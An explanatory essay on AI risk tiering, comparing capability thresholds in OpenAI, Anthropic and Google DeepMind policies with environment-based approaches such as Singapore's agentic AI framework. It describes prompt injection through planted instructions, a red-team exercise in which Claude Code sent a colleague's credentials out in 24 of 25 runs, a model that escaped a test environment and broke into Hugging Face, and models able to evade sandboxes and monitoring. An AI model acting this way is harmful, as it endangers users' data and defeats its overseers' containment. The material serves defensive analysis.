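# Deployment environment control as a variable in AI risk tiering

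## What risk tiers are and what makes an environment controlled

Risk tiering is a way of managing dangerous technology in which a regulator or company sorts systems into predefined categories, each with its own safety requirements. Rules for biological laboratories and industrial sites follow this pattern, and AI developers and governments have begun to apply it to AI.

AI agents are harder to sort into risk tiers because the harm they can do depends a good deal on where they run. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database. For example, a software company might use a coding agent to fix faults in its billing program. It could run the agent in a sealed container, a walled-off space inside a computer, with a copy of the code and no network connection. It could also run the agent on a developer's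 laptop, or directly on the live systems that charge customers. Or it could put the same agent on its website, with access to the web, to answer programming questions from the public. The model is the same in all four places, and people who write safety rules disagree about whether the requirements should depend on the model, the environment, or both.

### What a tier does

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases its categories on expected harm. It sketches four tiers, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and ties each to a response, which can range from a content filter on a released product to a halt to development. If no safeguard brings a system's risk down to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy it.

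Defining risk tiers in advance matters because a company with a finished product waiting for release is poorly placed to decide how much risk is too much. Caputo and colleagues warn that companies may cut corners where careful risk management would put them at a competitive disadvantage, and they expect this pressure to be heaviest around the most capable systems. Setting the boundaries before a system exists leaves less room for argument and gives engineers time to prepare. For example, protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has to start when training starts, so someone must forecast the model's tier before then.

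A category defined early may fit a system poorly once that system exists. To address this, the memo proposes a safety margin that keeps borderline cases out of the lower tier, and repeated sorting from before training until after release. A released system can change tier even if nobody has altered it, for instance because a new, skilled group of attackers has appeared.

### Hazard, exposure and residual risk

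Sorting by expected harm requires an estimate of harm, which can be confusing because "hazard" and "risk" sound like synonyms. *Hazard vs. Risk*, an explainer from the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), gives the example that a shark in the sea is a hazard, and swimming with it is a risk. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a function of the hazard's level and the likelihood that it will cause harm.

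Exposure connects the two. HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard*, a public health teaching text, defines it as the degree of contact with a hazardous agent. Exposure makes harm more likely but not certain, since most people who swim near a shark are not hurt. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and the EU guidelines that OPSS cites grade it partly by whether the victim can recover. The method in HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, guidance from Ireland's workplace safety authority, weighs severity alongside the level of exposure and the number of people exposed.

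Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, including isolation, are in place. A steel cage reduces a diver's exposure to a shark but does not make the shark less dangerous. The chance that a bar gives way is part of the residual risk.

Risk tiers need to account for both the probability and the severity of a harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the two, whereas epidemiologists often use "risk" to mean probability alone.

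In the coding example, the hazard is what the model can do, which includes writing and running programs, deleting files, and perhaps finding unknown software flaws. These abilities are the same in the container as on the live systems. Capability thresholds address the hazard by setting levels of model ability that trigger stricter requirements wherever the model runs. Rules about the environment mostly affect exposure, but they can also affect severity. For example, an agent that can reach only a spare copy of the billing program cannot overcharge anyone.

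Caputo and colleagues illustrate the sorting with a grid of likelihood against severity. In their example, an 85% chance of slight harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both count as acceptable, while a 95% chance of slight harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both count as unacceptable. Suppose the billing agent on the live systems has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. A container that reduced the chance to 1% would move the agent from unacceptable to acceptable without any change to the model. This is why the environment looks like a natural input to a tier. The percentages are invented, though, and Caputo and colleagues concede that many AI harms, including loss of control, are hard to quantify with current tools.

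### Two meanings of "sandbox"

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the code or agent inside it can access. According to *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, an application in a sandbox usually cannot reach the file system or the network. The definition dates from March 2000 and uses the Java applet, a small program that web pages used to run inside the browser, as its example. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems and add that such limits make a system easier to oversee. Some sandboxes are stricter than others. One may block all network traffic, while another may let the agent download software packages from an approved list, so the people who write those packages decide part of what enters the sandbox.

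A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal arrangement for testing under supervision. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), cites research that traces the concept to British financial technology regulation in 2016. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one, and the deadline has moved to 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Article 57 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, lets developers build and test AI systems for a limited time before they go on the market, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

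The American glossary and the European statute both use the phrase "controlled environment", which makes their meanings easy to confuse. In the glossary, control means restricted permissions, but in the statute it means a time limit, a plan and a supervising authority. An agent connected to live networks could in principle meet all the statute's conditions, so a company's report that its agent is "in a sandbox" doesn't establish whether the agent can reach the internet.

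### Six properties of control

An agent's operating environment is the set of systems, data, networks and people that it can affect or be affected by while it works. Environment control is the degree to which someone limits, knows and can observe what enters and leaves the environment. It helps to divide control into six properties, because a company can tighten any one of them without tightening the others.

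An agent's reach is everything it could change or disclose with the access it has. For example, an agent with write access to a billing database may corrupt it. Read-only access prevents that, but the agent can still disclose what it reads if it has some way to send the data out. Engineers often call the possible damage the agent's "blast radius".

A second property is the untrusted input that reaches the agent, meaning content from people or systems the operator does not control, such as web pages or incoming email. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they read as text, and do not reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore redirect an agent by planting instructions in text it will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, a customer's fault report might contain a line telling any agent that opens it to send the customer list to an outside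 address. Untrusted input does the most harm when the agent also has a long reach, since an agent that cannot change or disclose anything is a nuisance at worst.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. An agent often holds more of them than anyone intended. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that are automatically available where an agent runs. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing agents.

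The fourth property is who can use the agent. If access is limited to a handful of known engineers, there will be few attempts at misuse, and the company can trace those that occur. When anyone can use the agent, some people will eventually try to do harm with it, and the operator has to estimate how capable they are.

The severity of an agent's actions depends partly on whether someone can undo them. For example, an engineer can restore an overwritten file from yesterday's copy, but nobody can recall a customer record after it has been disclosed.

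The last factor is human oversight, and its timing matters. Someone who must approve each payment before it goes out can prevent a mistake, but someone who reads the log days later can only learn from it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition of an AI agent. For classifying environments, it is better to treat oversight as part of the environment, because adding a supervisor doesn't turn the billing agent into a different agent.

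The billing agent's four placements then look as follows, on fairly ordinary assumptions about how a software company works.

| Property | Sealed container | Developer's laptop | Company's live systems | Public service with web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | A disposable copy of the code | Any file the developer can edit, and online accounts the developer is logged into | The running billing program and the customer database | Each visitor's temporary workspace, and websites that accept submissions |
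| Untrusted input | Only what came in with the copy, such as outside code libraries | Web pages, downloaded packages, email | Text that customers typed into records and fault reports | Every question and every web page |
| Credentials | None | The developer's own logins | Keys to the database and to the release system | A low-value key for a search service |
| Who can use it | One engineer | One developer | The engineering team | Anyone |
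| Can someone undo its actions? | Yes, by deleting the container | Mostly, for code with saved versions; not for messages sent | Partly; backups restore data but do not recall a leak | Yes in the workspace; often not on outside websites |
| Is anyone watching? | Full log, and an engineer reads the result before using it | The developer, when looking at the screen | Automatic alerts and staff on duty | Automatic filters, and staff who read a sample |

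Only the container does well in every row. The other three placements have no natural order. The public service is the most exposed, since it constantly receives hostile text and hostile users, yet it holds almost nothing worth stealing. The live systems have a small group of trusted users and the most professional monitoring outside the container, but a single bad action there would do the most damage. The laptop's agent combines open access to the web with a full set of someone's logins, a risk that is easy to overlook because the laptop feels private.

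Any scheme that reduces these six properties to a few levels loses some detail. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), for instance, describes three permission levels for coding agents: reading only, editing inside a sandbox, and full access. The top level covers network access, credentials, deployment commands and destructive file operations, so the laptop, the live systems and the public website all fall into it, although their dangers are of different kinds. Three levels are easier to enforce than six properties, and a rule-maker may reasonably accept the loss.

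### Internal is not the same as isolated

The word "internal" is especially misleading here. It answers only one of the six questions, who can use the agent, but people tend to take it as an answer to the other five as well. The billing agent on the live systems is internal in the ordinary sense, since no outsider can log in to it, but it holds the keys to the customer database and reads text that outsiders wrote.

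The term "internal deployment" also covers environments with different levels of control. It means using a model inside the organisation that built it, including for research and testing, without offering it to the public. Such a model may run on a sealed test machine or have wide access to the developer's own systems. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) lists sandboxes and internal systems as separate grades of access.

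Many software companies run automated pipelines that test each code change and then release it to customers, and these pipelines have powerful credentials of their own. An agent with permission only to propose a change may therefore trigger a process that can do far more than the agent could do directly. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* treats such pipelines as a mechanism that amplifies an agent's privileges. A list of the credentials the company gave the agent would understate what the agent can cause to happen.

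### Control as a reason and as a requirement

Even if a company honestly describes its agent's environment on all six properties, the question remains how that description should affect the agent's tier. Caputo and colleagues allow for two uses of a safeguard. A rule may require it for every system that reaches a given tier, or a developer may apply it to move a system into a lower tier. A sealed container can be used either way.

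Suppose the upper tier requires a company to test how well its coding agent's model can attack software, have humans approve the agent's consequential actions, and isolate the agent. If control can lower the agent's tier, the company can show that its container leaves little residual risk and drop to a tier that requires neither the tests nor the approvals. If control is instead one of the upper tier's requirements, the model's ability puts the agent in that tier wherever it runs. The container then meets only the isolation requirement, and the company must still do the tests and get the approvals.

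If someone opens a network connection to save time, the lenient rule leaves the company with an untested system, because the container was its reason for skipping the tests. Under the strict rule the system has been tested, but the company has been paying for precautions against harms that the container was already preventing, and it had less reason to build a good container.

A rule that sorts AI agents into tiers can either let a more controlled environment lower the requirements or make control itself a requirement. The choice depends partly on how much the rule-maker trusts companies. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which a company picks its own mix of safeguards as long as total risk falls far enough, and isolation could easily count towards that reduction. They also describe a regulator who mandates particular safeguards for a tier regardless of cost. They think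 this may be better while the science is immature or where regulators doubt that companies will strike a good balance.

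## The case for setting tiers by what the model can do

The companies that build the most advanced models mostly follow the strict rule that capability thresholds set the tier and isolation does not lower it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

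### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

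Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it would create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

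To assign a model to a tier, OpenAI first runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would do the same. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for a slower study by outside experts.

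If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff identify the ways the proposed deployment could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and estimate the risk that remains. A panel makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI considers the deployment environment only after it has set a model's tier. One argument it accepts for a model's safety is that restricted permissions and containers leave the model no way to cause the harm, but these restrictions do not lower a High model's tier.

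The two thresholds also require safeguards at different stages. A High model needs security controls while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model needs those safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so the framework called for halting further development until it had.

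### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply that instruction sooner than it probably expected. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High in this category. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

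OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the confirmation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

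OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm far enough. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's internal measures included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The "Critical" tier therefore imposes demanding conditions but does not ban release.

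OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. It announced a rewrite on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described safeguards that vary with a model's environment as well as its capability. Besides the Astra results, the company cited an incident in which another of its models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

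OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training practices as still in progress. A separate document from May (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In effect, OpenAI worked out what a Critical model requires while already developing one, and published the answer in a series of announcements.

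### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled in name on laboratory biosafety levels, and each level was a set of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt the next set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would need.

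According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A footnote in the policy weakened this commitment by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

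ASL-3 took effect for some models in May 2025. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considers this a success for the policy because the need to meet the standard led it to build better safeguards.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, changed the design. Williams and Freund list what Anthropic dropped:

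- the language that implied a pause;
- the ladder itself, which had set out safeguards for two levels beyond current models (the new policy looks only one level ahead);
- the company's own commitment to protect weights against theft by states, which became a recommendation for the whole industry;
- the promise to make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

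Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and still commits to them for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It added a public list of non-binding safety goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the overall danger from its models. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

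Anthropic made three more, smaller revisions by the end of May, each described in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause if it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside review of the Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None restored the ladder or the commitment to pause.

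Anthropic still uses capability thresholds, but the consequences of crossing one are now less automatic. Under the old policy, the company had to have a particular set of safeguards in place or stop. Now, when a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research, for example, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals on its public list.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

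Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels", which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. To set one, the company traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

Some critical levels concern the misuse of models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, or large-scale manipulation of people. Others concern a model's ability to carry out AI research, which could make AI risks in general harder to manage. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harms. They cover weapons of mass destruction, and AI research together with misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

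The company tests a new model before its first external release. It also sets "alert thresholds", intended to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The framework treats a model that has not reached any critical level as acceptable for further development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities that the harmful scenarios require. This decision depends only on the model's capabilities, regardless of where it will run.

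A model that reaches a capability level needs security for its weights and often safeguards on its use. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may consider how widely it will deploy the model and what other public models can already do. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework relies on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

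### Where the frameworks separate internal from external use

Although capability sets the tier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both vary some requirements according to whether a model stays inside the company.

| Threshold | During development | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Safeguards against misuse |
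| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment, if the deployment is large | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing further listed | Nothing further listed |
| OpenAI: Critical in any category | Safeguards against severe harm | The same safeguards continue | The same safeguards continue |
| Google DeepMind: misuse levels | Security for the weights | Nothing further required | Safeguards on use |
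| Google DeepMind: critical levels for AI research | Security for the weights | Safeguards on use, if the deployment is high-risk | Safeguards on use |

Limiting a model to company staff reduces the risk of misuse, because there are far fewer malicious users among staff than among the public. It does not protect against a misaligned model, which can do damage without a malicious user. Such a model may even be more dangerous inside the company, where it could be running on the systems used to train and test the next model.

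The frameworks therefore already account for one property of the environment, who can use the agent, but they cover the other five much less. The words "large" and "high-risk" leave room to consider an agent's reach, and Anthropic's new policy goes a little further. It has a category called "high-stakes sabotage", which Williams and Freund describe as the risk that a model with extensive access to sensitive assets manipulates how its successors are trained or deployed. A model without that access could not do this, however capable it was. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

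### Why capability is an attractive basis for a tier

The main argument for capability tiers is that copying a model's weights also copies its abilities. A container around a billing agent limits what the agent can reach, but it does not stop an intruder from copying the weights out of storage. Anyone who has a copy can run the model with full internet access and no monitoring.

If a rule set tiers by environment alone, a dangerous model kept in a sealed laboratory would fall into the lowest tier, and its developer would have no duty to guard the weights more closely than those of a harmless model. Capability tiers avoid this problem. OpenAI requires security controls for a model rated High in any of its three categories, and those controls are the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement.

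Developers also cannot promise that theft will not happen. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Publishing the weights has the same effect as theft, except that the developer chooses it. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control the environments in which people run the model, and it cannot take the weights back. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment.

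An engineer can also loosen an environment in a few minutes by opening a network connection, but tightening it again can take much longer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. According to OpenAI, a significant number of these runs were still on hold on 18 August.

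Better tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights, so OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Still, a tier based on capability is less likely than one based on the deployment environment to become wrong suddenly because one person took a shortcut.

A developer can also test a model's abilities before anyone has decided where to use it. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. A developer can't set a tier based on the environment until someone proposes an environment, and by then there may be a launch date.

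A developer may also have too many deployment environments to inspect. It may sell access to one model to a hospital, a bank, a student with a laptop and millions of other customers. It sees the requests that reach the model, but usually not the systems customers have connected it to. One assessment of the model covers every customer, and the safeguards that follow from it can work without knowledge of the customer's systems. For example, OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, whoever the customer is.

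Finally, a model's capability can affect how much protection an environment's controls provide. OpenAI gives this as one of the dangers of High cybersecurity ability, because a model that could get around sandboxes or monitoring would make it harder for the company to manage every other risk. Anyone who wants to count a container as protection therefore first has to know whether the model is capable enough to defeat it.

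### Thresholds are hard to judge

Setting tiers by capability assumes that developers can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

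The company had similar trouble assessing whether its models could do AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. But it added that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

This kind of uncertainty is dangerous when one answer would be much more expensive for the developer than the other. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as part of its case for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

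The usual reply is that a developer who cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold should act as if it has. Anthropic says it did this where its models came close to a threshold, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. Some models will get safeguards they do not need, but that is tolerable when the alternative is a catastrophe. However, Anthropic also found that a company that is unsure about its own model has a weak case when it asks governments and competitors to act.

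Precaution does not help, however, if the developer suspects nothing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A rule requiring monitoring for every agent able to run code would not have depended on that estimate. But the test environment also failed to contain the model, so the incident hardly shows that environments are easier to judge than capabilities.

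### Equal capability does not mean equal risk

The other objection is that a capability tier treats the billing agent in a sealed container and the same agent on the live systems as equally dangerous, when the agent on the live systems is plainly more dangerous. Developers' own practice supports this objection, since the same weights pose different risks depending on who has access. Google DeepMind may skip its capability assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, if it judges the residual risk acceptable. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and it notes that some of its published test results reflect this special access rather than the version ordinary customers use.

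Supporters of capability tiers can answer that the tier only decides which dangers a developer must address, and that the environment still counts when the developer chooses how to address them. They can also argue that if a mistake about an environment could kill thousands of people, it makes sense to take some precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

That answer is convincing for the harms these frameworks cover, but they cover only the most extreme ones. Suppose the billing agent runs on a model far below every threshold and has credentials for the live customer database. It could delete every customer's records, or send them to a stranger because of an instruction hidden in a fault report. This would be a disaster for the company and its customers, but the damage would be far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI leaves harms of this size to its other safety measures.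 How much damage the agent can do depends mainly on the credentials it has and the text it reads.

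## The case for setting tiers by where the agent runs and what it can reach

An agent can do harm even when its underlying model isn't dangerous. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports an example from the head of Singapore's technology and media agency. An agent handling an online sale gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. No capability threshold covers something as ordinary as sending an address. The agent could do this because it had the address and a way to send messages.

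Supporters of environment-based tiers think an agent's requirements should depend on its access. A company would check what the agent can access, who can influence it and whether anyone can undo its actions, and would apply strict rules only where the answers are worrying.

### Action-space and autonomy in Singapore's framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI takes this approach. It guides organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the digital ministry's January announcement of the first version, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). These organisations often can't test a model the way OpenAI does, but they know which databases they are about to connect the agent to.

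IMDA published version 1.5 of its voluntary framework in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, reports that the government told parliament in October it was reviewing how to strengthen its rules for agents.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two things people tend to merge when they call an agent powerful. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

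An agent's autonomy can vary independently of what it can reach and change. In IMDA's example of a software engineering agent, one version can search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot change files or reach outside systems. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only if a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. The version with the most autonomy and access browses the web, writes code and releases it to users by itself. All of these versions could run on the same model.

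The framework grades an agent's access to systems as follows:

- **Sandboxes only:** the agent's tools cannot affect any other system.
- **Internal systems:** the agent can, for example, search and update the organisation's own databases.
- **External systems:** the agent can retrieve or change data through services that other organisations run.

At any grade, it also matters whether the agent can only read data or can change it too. IMDA singles out "computer use" agents, which operate a browser and a desktop. A company normally limits an agent's action-space by choosing its tools one by one. But a computer use agent can do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen, so a list of its tools is little help in judging its reach.

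### Why external access counts twice

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists five factors that affect each. Access to external systems is the only factor on both lists.

Access to outside systems affects impact because an agent that sends data to an outside service can leak that data, or disrupt the service by making too many requests. It also affects likelihood because outside systems contain untrusted input, so an agent that reads the open web is more exposed to prompt injection than one that reads only documents written by trusted colleagues.

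This makes an outside connection more serious than it looks on either list alone. If connecting the billing agent to the web doubled both the chance of a serious failure and the damage from one, the expected harm would quadruple.

IMDA's lists of factors cover how sensitive the data is, how complex the task is, whether someone can reverse the agent's actions, and how much an outside supplier lets the organisation see. They do not include the underlying model's ability, although IMDA says they are not exhaustive. An organisation could therefore complete the whole assessment without knowing which model its agent uses. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, starts from the model.

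The middle access grades are less reliable, because an internal system like the billing agent's may hold text that outsiders wrote. One of IMDA's own case studies describes Stability Solutions, a blockchain company that runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. It gave its first public agent a specially selected dataset and had employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent saw them. These precautions make sense because strangers can attack a public agent directly. But a malicious message could do more damage if it reached one of the internal agents, which write code and fix network problems.

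### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

IMDA leaves each organisation to decide how much residual risk it can accept, rather than setting tiers itself. It publishes case studies of how companies have made that decision. The most detailed comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software.

Dayos replaced its ticketing system with an agent that handles every internal IT request. Before launching the agent, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

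| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolve the ticket with the user who raised it, without an engineer; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs |
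| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

The same agent appears in every row. Dayos assigns a tier to each action, so the agent can reset a password without an engineer but has no part in a software release. A capability threshold could not make this distinction, because the model is equally capable on every ticket. Dayos also plans to reconsider some of the third-tier actions as safeguards improve.

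Some of the tier assignments are debatable. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The difference between an "access request" in the lowest tier and a "permission modification" in the highest also looks small. IMDA reports that the change saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not how safe the scheme is.

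The tiers limit damage only if the agent's permissions match them. If Dayos told the agent not to release software but left it with the credentials to do so, the top tier would work only if the agent obeyed. IMDA advises organisations to block a forbidden tool through access controls instead of instructing the agent not to use it.

### How Anthropic isolates three products

Anthropic sets capability thresholds for its models, but it chooses how to isolate each product partly based on who will use it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three isolation designs.

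The simplest setup is for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which can also write and run code. The code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last for one session. The agent cannot access the user's computer, so the user does not have to supervise it.

Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this reasonable because most users were developers who could understand the requests. However, users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of these may have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more.

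It then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and can make changes within the project folder, but has no network access by default. Because the sandbox limits what a mistake can affect, the agent no longer has to ask permission for most steps, and the number of requests fell by 84%.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and its users often cannot tell whether a command is safe, so asking for their approval would add little protection. Anthropic instead put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could access the folder the user had chosen and very little else, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

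Anthropic's general rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. Dayos instead bases its tiers on the action and how bad a mistake would be. Human oversight is one of the six properties of control, and under Anthropic's rule, weaker oversight calls for tighter limits on what the agent can reach.

Isolation also has drawbacks. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent out of the machine and left only code execution inside. Tighter limits on the agent's reach also made its actions harder to observe, and customers' security teams complained that their monitoring software could not detect activity inside the virtual machine.

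### Where training the model does not help

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, which works fairly well. Anthropic reports that in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, the success rate was around 5–6%.

The higher figure is the relevant one for many agents. Someone who wants to redirect the billing agent can file a hundred fault reports as easily as one. A 5% chance that the attack succeeds might be tolerable if the agent can only draft a reply, but not if it can export the customer database.

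Training did even less to stop the attack in an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026. An Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary work but included instructions to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Across 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

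The training failed here because the instruction came from the user, who did not know what it contained. Defences against prompt injection are designed to detect text meant to turn an agent against its user. Anthropic says a human contractor would also have followed the instruction. It concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing connection or by keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them.

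The 24 out of 25 result comes from one prompt, so it does not show how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic also doesn't report repeating the runs with the limits in place. Still, the reasoning behind its conclusion is hard to fault, since an agent cannot send a file it cannot open.

### The TrustX rubric

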